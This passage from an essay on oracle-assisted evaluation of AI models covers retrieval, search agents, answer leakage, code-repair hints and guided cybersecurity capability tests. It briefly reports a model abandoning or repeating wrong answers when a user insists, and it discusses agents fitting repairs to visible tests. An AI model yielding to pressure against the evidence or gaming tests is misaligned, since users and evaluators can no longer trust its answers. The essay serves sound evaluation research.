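This shows that distraction isn't the whole explanation. The test measures the effect of the distance between the evidence and the question, not the effect of the amount of text. Du and colleagues suggest that models handle such distances badly because of the positions they saw in training. But length also mattered when the evidence came directly before the question. Putting 30,000 blank spaces in front of both reduced accuracy by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral.

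It is unclear how far this applies to other models. The Llama and Mistral models tested have only 7 or 8 billion parameters. With blank spaces as filler, GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any task, and Gemini 2.0 improved on school math. A Claude model lost 67.6 points on the multiple-choice questions, but its figures are hard to trust. Its published results for two other tasks are identical, probably because of a copying error. Du and colleagues did not check recitation for these three models, which sometimes refused to recite long inputs.

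The recitation test also has a weakness, because a model that can recite a passage on request may still fail to retrieve it while solving the problem. "Perfect retrieval" in this study therefore means only that the model could retrieve the evidence when asked.

In Du and colleagues' remedy, the model first recites the relevant evidence, then solves the problem in a new prompt that contains only the recited text and the question. On school math problems padded with 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. Without the padding, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 76.2%, so about five or six of the 31 points may come from reciting the evidence and the rest from the shorter prompt. For GPT-4o, on a benchmark of questions about several documents, the gain was at most 4 points. The second prompt resembles an own-plan condition, and comparing it with an oracle prompt of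 the same length would show how much accuracy could improve with better evidence, apart from the benefit of a shorter input.

Evaluators can keep input length from affecting an oracle gain by leaving the whole document in the prompt and telling the model which pages matter, or by comparing the right evidence with a control input of the same length. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) took the second approach with BrowseComp-Plus questions that four models had answered wrongly from memory. Each model received either passages that contained the answer or a similar amount of text on the same topic without it. The prompt also included the model's earlier wrong answer, worded as an uncertain guess. Accuracy was 87.3 percentage points higher with the passages that contained the answer, a difference that length cannot explain.

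Other parts of the prompt could still change the score when the passages stayed the same. Nemotron, a 30-billion-parameter model from Nvidia, answered 73.2% of the questions correctly when it received only the right passages, but 57.2% when the conversation also contained its earlier wrong answer, now stated with confidence. The other three models' scores changed by no more than about two points. When a user insisted on the wrong answer and asked for confirmation, Nemotron's accuracy fell to 40.3% and gpt-oss-120b's fell from 94.9% to 82.4%. On the 67 questions that gpt-oss-120b no longer answered correctly under this pressure, it declined to answer 34 times and repeated the wrong answer 19 times.

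### Extra pages beside the right one

A real retriever that found every relevant page would usually return some irrelevant ones too. An oracle that supplies only the relevant pages is therefore a higher standard than a retriever that misses none.

Sourati and colleagues measured the difference on questions for which the top three search results included every correct page. On these questions, the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra scored only 1.9 to 4.2 points lower than they did with the correct pages alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 19.9 points lower and Gemini 2.5 Flash 25.9 points lower. In 87% of the Gemini errors, the model cited the correct page but took the wrong value from it.

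Two or fewer extra pages add little length, so their content is the more likely cause. A retriever selects pages that resemble the question, and such pages may contain similar tables with different numbers. Sourati and colleagues used the same prompt and image resolution in both conditions, and the difference disappeared for one-page documents, where both conditions supply the same page. The comparison between model families is less controlled. The Gemini models, from 2025, are older than the others, and the researchers used a different retriever for them, so the extra pages were not the same.

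The distinction affects what to repair. For the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra, most of the gap between scores with search results and scores with the right pages came from searches that missed a page, which lowered their scores by 35 to 39 points. For the Gemini models, more than four-fifths of the gap would have remained even if the retriever had found every page.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and MUSE Glimmer scored almost the same when given the right pages, 74.0% and 73.9%, so the oracle score alone would not have shown how they differed in other conditions. MUSE Glimmer was seven points ahead with search results from the same retriever, but almost three points behind when both had to go through every page. In the every-page condition, Sourati and colleagues split longer documents into batches and had the model combine its findings afterwards, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of length.

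### Agents that keep searching

In all the oracle conditions so far, the model received its evidence once. A search agent chooses each query after seeing the previous results, so correcting the first results can change every later query. An evaluator therefore cannot prepare all the right results in advance, just as they cannot prepare all the right plans for other agents that work in a loop.

*CoSearch* (Zeng, Collins and colleagues, 2026) built its oracle during the run. After each query, a retriever found 50 candidate passages from Wikipedia. The oracle moved every passage containing the correct final answer to the top of the list, and the agent saw the first five. Answers were scored from 0 to 1 by their word overlap with the correct answer. Across seven sets of questions, the oracle raised the average score from 0.546 to 0.626 for an agent with 7 billion parameters and from 0.440 to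 0.558 for one with 3 billion.

Better search results also made the agent search less. It finished 87% of questions in one or two searches with the oracle, but needed three searches for 55% of them with an ordinary ranking program. The gain therefore includes the effects of both better passages and stopping earlier. Zeng and colleagues plot the oracle's scores over the course of training, so the agent may also have learned from the better results, which would add to the gain.

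Zeng and colleagues describe the oracle as an upper bound on ranking, but it promotes only passages that contain the final answer. One of their questions asks where the director of the film *When a Man Sees Red* died. The agent first has to find out who the director was. A passage that names him may not mention where he died, and the oracle would then leave it wherever the retriever put it. For a yes-or-no question, the oracle would promote any passage that happened to contain the correct word. A better ranking program could therefore beat this oracle. On one of the seven question sets, the system they trained scored 0.587 against the oracle's 0.584, though a difference that small could easily be chance.

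An agent may also have the right page in its search results and never open it. In Pagadala and colleagues' experiments, agents saw a title and a short preview for each of five results, and could open pages for up to 20 rounds. When each search returned 20 results instead of five, the share of documents containing the answer that agents found rose by 8.6 percentage points, but accuracy hardly changed (+0.5 points, 95% interval −5.0 to 6.0).

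The researchers then took a smaller set of 25 or 26 questions and placed a page with the answer at the top of the first list of results. The agents still opened a decisive page in fewer than half of the runs. Compared with unaided search, accuracy rose by 22.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 10.0 for Nemotron, though the gain for Nemotron could be due to chance. Putting the decisive passage in the prompt raised accuracy by 57.1 points for Qwen3.5 and 26.0 for Nemotron.

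All three interventions improve retrieval in some sense, but Qwen3.5 gained more than twice as much from the third as from the second. Even with the third, Nemotron performed well below the level it reached when given the same passages and no search tool.

| Model | Right passage, search tool available | Right passage, no search tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 44 of 50 correct | 89 of 100 correct |
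| Nemotron | 21 of 52 correct | 93 of 104 correct |

In 19 of the 51 runs that Nemotron completed with the right passage in its prompt, it kept searching until it reached the 20-round limit and gave no answer. When it did give a readable answer, it was right 21 times out of 26. Most of its remaining error was therefore a failure to stop searching and answer, which is not well described as poor retrieval or poor reading.

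The two columns also differ in where the passage appeared. With the search tool, it was in the system message, which carries an agent's standing instructions. Without the tool, it was in the user's message. This difference probably explains little of the gap. On nine questions without a search tool, Nemotron scored 31 out of 36 with the passages in the user's message and 24 out of 36 with them in the system message. Six of the 12 errors with the system message were correct numbers that the scorer rejected because the model had added a unit or a description.

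In another experiment, on 100 questions, Pagadala and colleagues gave the agents a hint before they began to search. A correct hint raised accuracy from 29% to 46% for Qwen3.5 and from 13% to 34% for Nemotron. With a wrong hint, Qwen3.5 scored 26% and Nemotron 19%, so some of Nemotron's gain may not depend on the hint being correct. Scores also vary between runs, and Qwen3.5's score without a hint fell from 29% to 25% when the researchers repeated the run.

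The correct hint affected the agents' searches as well as their beliefs and answers. With it, Qwen3.5 found 57.9% of the answer-bearing documents, up from 50.4%, and Nemotron found 35.2%, up from 24.6%. This may be because a suggested name is a useful search term.

The hint was apparently the right answer, offered as a guess. Qwen3.5 could have scored 100% by repeating it, but it got 54 of the 100 questions wrong. The agent could not tell that the guess was right without finding support for it. Any run that ended without a properly marked answer also counted as wrong.

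## How much of the answer the supplied information contains

In the last of the search experiments, the correct hint was apparently the right answer itself. This is an extreme case of **answer leakage**, a problem that affects most oracle tests. Evaluators usually obtain the correct intermediate result by working backwards from a known solution, so it may contain part of the final answer or make that answer easy to guess. Leakage doesn't affect the measurement, claim (a) from earlier, but it undermines the forecast, claim (b), because no real upstream step can pass on information that only the answer key contains.

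### From a faint hint to a near-answer

In the ferry example, the evaluator could add any of these lines to the question.

| Added line | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|
| "The charge was more than 40,000 euros." | Almost everything |
| "The route carried 48,260 passengers in 2024." | Choose the calculation and do it |
| "The company owes the charge on 38,260 passengers." | Multiply by the right rate |
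| "The charge is 38,260 × 1.15." | One multiplication |
| "The charge is 43,999 euros." | Copy the answer |

A model that scores 95% when given the fourth line has shown only that it can multiply. One that scores 40% probably has a serious problem with multiplication, because there is little else left to get wrong. With the first line, a score of 95% would be impressive, and a score of 40% could be due to errors in any of the steps.

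A simple formula shows why leakage affects high scores more than low ones. Let *s* be the share of questions that the model can answer from the supplied information without doing the downstream steps, and *d* its accuracy on the other questions. If it gets all the leaked questions right, its oracle score is

*A* = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *d*

and therefore *d* = (*A* − *s*) / (1 − *s*). For the ferry model's score of 81%, the result depends heavily on *s*.

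| Questions answerable from the added information alone | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|
| 0% | 81% |
| 30% | 73% |
| 60% | 53% |
| 80% | 5% |

In this formula *d* is never larger than *A*, so leakage can make the downstream steps look better than they are but not worse. A low score is still good evidence of a weakness if the model could use the information in the form supplied and had reason to trust it. The search agents did not have reason to trust their hint.

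### Solution outlines for programming contests

After a programming contest, the problem setters often publish an outline of each solution that explains the algorithm in words. In *Idea First, Code Later*, Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026) collected 83 problems with expert outlines and the full official tests from regional university contests and exams in a competitive programming course. For each problem, each of nineteen models had one attempt to write a C++ program without an outline, one with its own outline, and one with the expert's.

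| Model | No outline | Own outline | Expert outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 68.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4% | 45.8% | 72.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41.0% | 31.3% | 59.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.9% | 45.8% | 43.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 19.3% | 48.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.8% | 6.0% | 8.4% |
| Average of all 19 | 23.2% | 23.1% | 37.7% |

An expert outline contains the algorithm, which is most of what these contests test, but not the program. Llama-3.3-70B's score of 8.4% suggests that turning an outline into a working program takes skill. The outlines therefore fall somewhere between a hint and an answer, and the remaining failures are worth examining.

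Hadhoud and colleagues attribute all of those failures to implementation, meaning turning a correct algorithm into correct and fast code. But some of their other results suggest that the experts' outlines were also hard to use. The experts wrote for people who know the standard techniques of contest programming, and left out steps that such readers would fill in. Models wrote much longer outlines, and an expert judged one of DeepSeek-R1's easier to follow than the official version of the same idea. DeepSeek-R1 solved 38 problems with its own outlines and 36 with the experts'. That difference could easily be chance, but the researchers also gave three other models outlines written by strong models, and some of the three did better with those than with the experts'. The expert condition is therefore not an upper bound on how well a model can do with a correct outline.

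A smaller analysis gives a more direct estimate of implementation failures. An expert who had competed in the world finals checked 22 outlines that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 had written for 11 problems. Fifteen were correct, and 12 of those led to programs that passed every test. Of the other three programs, two were too slow and one crashed. None of the seven flawed outlines led to a program that passed. The models thus failed to implement a correct algorithm in only three of 15 cases, but the problems for which they found one were probably easier than average.

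The models also could not run their programs and fix mistakes. A failure in this study therefore shows only that a model did not write a correct program on its first attempt, not that it was unable to implement the algorithm.

### Five kinds of information about a bug

Software repair offers many more kinds of partial answer. Li and colleagues extracted five from the reference fix and the benchmark's tests, and added them to a programming agent's instructions. The table shows how they obtained each kind and how much it raised the agent's success rate on bug fixes, which was 23.2% without help.

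| Information | How the researchers obtained it | What it reveals | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression tests | The list of existing tests that must keep passing, and the command that runs them | What the fix must not break | +6.0 |
| Edit location | The files, functions and lines that the reference fix changes | Where the fix goes | +13.9 |
| API usage | Function calls that the reference fix adds or changes, with their arguments and approximate position | Fragments of the fix | +14.5 |
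| Execution context | The chain of function calls that leads to the failure, with nearby code | How the failure arises, and often where | +16.6 |
| Reproduction tests | The code of the tests that expose the bug, and the command that runs them | What the fix must do to pass | +44.1 |

API usage is the only kind of information that contains pieces of the new code, but it helped only a third as much as the reproduction tests, which contain none. The gains therefore do not simply depend on how much of the reference fix each kind reveals. The reproduction tests reveal the standard used to grade the repair. Leakage can come from the solution or from the grading, and comparing the supplied information with the reference fix would detect only leakage from the solution.

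Some of the five also overlap. Many bugs produce a wrong result without an error message that leads back to the faulty code. For these bugs, Li and colleagues recorded function calls at the location of the reference fix, so the "execution context" also pointed to the edit location. It then helped about as much as the location itself.

Li and colleagues checked whether the reproduction tests revealed too much of the answer. They inspected 50 of the agent's repairs by hand and had GPT-5 review the rest, and found none that satisfied the tests without solving the problem. They also replaced the test code with a plain-language summary of what the tests require, and the gain fell by only 4%. This rules out copying from the test code as the main explanation for the gain, but information could still have leaked from the grading, because a language model had written the summary from the hidden tests.

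However, a good agent may be able to work out that information. When a stronger model supplied the information instead, without seeing the reference fix or the hidden tests, its reproduction tests raised a weaker model's success rate by 19 to 28 points, depending on the benchmark. The other four kinds of information added 2 to 14 points. Of the agent-written tests the researchers checked, only 20.5% fully reproduced the bug and 55.5% missed some cases, so even incomplete tests seem useful.

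These gains come mostly from the stronger model's abilities. When the weak model did both jobs, its success rate rose by at most 4%. The stronger model may also have worked out much of the repair while searching and passed on part of it, since it cannot list the functions a fix should call without some idea of the fix.

With all five kinds of information, the agent repaired at least 97% of the bugs in each of four combinations of model and benchmark. One of the models was GPT-4o, an older model that repaired only 39.4% of the tasks on the same benchmark with the execution context alone. Its nearly perfect score with all five kinds must come mostly from the added information, so a high score can show little about the model's own ability.

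On Python tasks from the difficult benchmark SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5 succeeded 48.2% of the time when it was given the location of the change and the function calls from the new code, and 80.0% of the time when it was given the location and the reproduction tests. Many of its failures with the function calls were therefore probably due to not knowing exactly what the repair had to do, rather than being unable to write it. Bug descriptions are often vague, and the hidden tests may require behavior that the descriptions don't mention.

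### Knowing where to make the repair

The correct location for a code fix reveals fairly little of the answer, because it leaves open what is wrong there and what should replace it. *Beyond Localization* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave three repair systems the files and line ranges that the reference fix changes, but none of its new code. All three systems used the language model DeepSeek-V3 and attempted the same 300 repairs.

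| System | Finding the location itself | With the correct location | Rescued | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 28.0% | 40.3% | 46 | 9 |
| KGCompass | 29.3% | 43.0% | 54 | 13 |
| ExpeRepair | 32.7% | 39.0% | 43 | 24 |

The supplied location does not seem to have revealed much more about the answer than an ordinary search would. When the systems found at least one of the right line ranges themselves, they succeeded 34.8% to 45.5% of the time, close to their scores with the oracle. These bugs may have been easier, so the comparison is only approximate.

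Zhao and colleagues conclude that once a system knows the location, most of the remaining difficulty is in producing the repair. How large that difficulty is depends on how the system presents the location to the model. When the researchers built the prompts the same way for all three systems, the success rate was 51.0%. The original prompts, not DeepSeek-V3, therefore accounted for about 8 to 12 points of the error that remained with the correct location.

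Further information about the code also helped. Zhao and colleagues added KGCompass's evidence to Agentless's prompt and counted a bug as repaired if any of ten attempts succeeded. The success rate rose from 51.0% to 60.7%. When they instead added control text of the same length, the rate was 51.0% with meaningless filler and 49.3% with evidence about a different bug in the same project. The model could evidently write some of the missing repairs when given more relevant information about the code, so its failures when given only the location are weak evidence of a limit on its ability to write repairs.

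### Bug reports that already contain the fix

Leakage can also affect the unassisted condition. In most repair benchmarks, the question *x* is a report that someone filed on GitHub, and some of those who filed reports had already worked out what to change.

In *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents*, Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026) labeled the contents of 441 bug reports from the widely used benchmark SWE-bench Verified. About 19% suggested a fix in words and 9% suggested one in code. Of the 114 suggestions, 68 described the complete reference fix, 29 described part of it, 13 proposed an alternative and 4 were misleading. Up to 15% of the reports therefore contained the whole answer.

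To measure the effect, they took 65 reports that contained every main kind of information, removed one kind at a time, and had three models attempt each version three times. Removing the suggested fixes multiplied the odds of success by 0.65. Removing both the suggestions and the clues to the bug's location multiplied them by 0.42. If an agent would otherwise repair a bug 60% of the time, its success rate would fall to about 49% in the first case and 39% in the second. Removing only the location clues had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance.

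Success fell by 11% when the researchers removed a complete suggested solution, but did not change when they removed a partial one. If the agent already has a bug's location or solution, an evaluator who supplies it adds no new information, so the oracle gain will be too small.

The same problem complicates comparisons in which the bug report is the oracle. In the benchmark *SWE-sweep* (2026), agents must find and fix many bugs in a codebase without being told what is wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 2.9% of them, and 75.3% when it received the original reports. The paper concludes that finding the bugs is the hard part. Suggested fixes could explain the whole 72-point gain only if they appear in a much larger share of these reports than of those in SWE-bench Verified, but some of the gain may come from being told how to repair a bug and not just that it exists. Removing the suggestions from the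 reports would show how much.

However, removing text has effects besides the loss of information. *What Makes a Good Bug Report for an AI Agent?* (Khatib, Mathews and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 kinds of changes to task descriptions from SWE-bench Pro. Flattening lists or deleting section headings could lower the success rate even when no content was lost. Bruno and colleagues had two people check every altered report and repair broken sentences, which reduces this problem but may not eliminate it.

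### Relevant facts, then the conclusion

Tsunokake and colleagues' support questions show how much the meaning of an oracle score can change within one study. They trained a version of Qwen2.5-72B on the manuals for a family of business software, then tested it on ten questions that were too hard for the ordinary help desk. They compared its answers with those of the original model and GPT-4o.

The relevant passages from the manuals were a fair oracle, because a model could have learned them from its training data. The original model's score with these passages in its prompt was also an accurate forecast, since the adapted model matched it after training, answering 39% of the questions correctly without help.

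The conclusions were much closer to the answer. The researchers wrote them from the same checklists that a second model used to grade the answers. In an example they made up to resemble their confidential data, the grader checks whether the answer uses a particular command to produce the previous day's report and adds up three named counters. The supplied conclusion names the command, the report and all three counters.

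GPT-4o scored over 90% when the prompt included the conclusions. Tsunokake and colleagues infer that a strong model would be good enough for real use if it could recall the facts and reason over them. But GPT-4o mostly had to restate what was in the prompt, so its score is better evidence that the prompts contained what the grader checked for.

The adapted model's remaining errors are more informative, because it still failed some attempts when the conclusions gave it nearly everything it needed. The researchers think this is because it composes long answers poorly. Its score with the conclusions was even lower when they shortened the final stage of training or left out general Japanese text, which supports their explanation. The test had only ten questions, all about one family of products, so it is unclear how common the problem would be elsewhere.

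### Step-by-step help in capability tests

Evaluators testing for dangerous capabilities sometimes give a model help for a different purpose. If the model cannot complete a cyberattack even with step-by-step guidance, they may be reassured that it could not complete one alone.

*Cybench* (2024) contains 40 tasks from security competitions in which contestants break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string, called a flag. In its guided mode, a series of smaller questions leads the model toward the flag. None of the eight models tested found more than seven flags with this help. GPT-4o found seven, Claude 3.5 Sonnet six and o1-preview four. Scores on the smaller questions were more useful than flag counts for comparing models, because most models solved at least part of many tasks they could not complete.

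Those results are now mainly of historical interest. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a small model trained for security work, reports that the best systems can solve more than 80% of 33 selected Cybench challenges without guidance, with GPT-5.5 solving 27 and alias3, a specialized model, solving 28. Because whole challenges no longer separate the strongest models, the paper uses the 171 guided questions instead. The best comparison model answers 56.1% of these questions correctly.

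This does not mean that current models fail almost half of the individual steps even with help, because the guided test allows only one attempt per question and a small budget. In the tests of complete challenges, each model had three attempts, with up to 300 interactions per attempt. The small budget keeps scores low enough to distinguish between models, but it also makes a failure poor evidence of what a model cannot do.

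Poorly chosen help also weakens the assurance. Like some of the supplied plans described earlier, it may address a step the model could already do, be too brief, or distract the model from a solution it would have found by itself.

An evaluator who wants to rely on a failure should therefore show that the same help lets another solver succeed, such as a person with modest security experience or a weaker model. The test should also include help that comes close to giving the answer, because a model that fails with a faint hint may succeed with a slightly better one. The evidence of a limit is much stronger if the model is told the vulnerability and how to exploit it and still fails repeatedly with a generous budget.

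Evaluators should also count a task as within a model's ability if the model completes it in any condition. Guidance can lower scores, so an assurance based only on the guided run could miss tasks that the model can do without guidance.

### Measuring leakage

The most direct test for leakage is to supply the information without the question. Accuracy in this condition, minus the accuracy expected from guessing, gives a rough estimate of *s* in the formula above. On a multiple-choice test, the model would receive only the answer options and the oracle input. In software repair, it would receive the code and the reproduction tests but not the bug report. If it still repaired most of the bugs, the tests would be serving as a complete description of the task.

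Partial leakage may not be enough to change the model's answer. An evaluator can detect it from the probability that the model assigns to the right answer *y* with the information *z* and without it, leaving out the question both times:

leakage in bits = log₂ [*p*(*y* | *z*) / *p*(*y*)]

On a question with four equally likely options, information that raises the probability of the right answer from 25% to 50% leaks one bit, and information that raises it to 100% leaks two.

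Both measures miss information that completes most of the steps toward the answer but still requires a small part of the question. For example, someone told only that "the company owes the charge on 38,260 passengers" can't calculate the ferry charge without the rate, but once the question supplies the rate, only one multiplication remains.

Testing a much weaker model can help detect such cases. If it also scores highly when given the question and the information, little of the task is left, as when GPT-4o scored 97%. If it still does badly, as Llama-3.3-70B did with the contest outlines, substantial work remains.

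Evaluators need a separate check for leakage from the grading. They can split the tests that expose a bug into two groups, give one to the agent, and grade the repair only on the other. If the repair scores much lower on the withheld tests than on the ones the agent saw, that suggests the agent fitted its repair to the tests it saw. The two groups must cover different cases, because near-copies of the withheld tests would reveal the same requirements.
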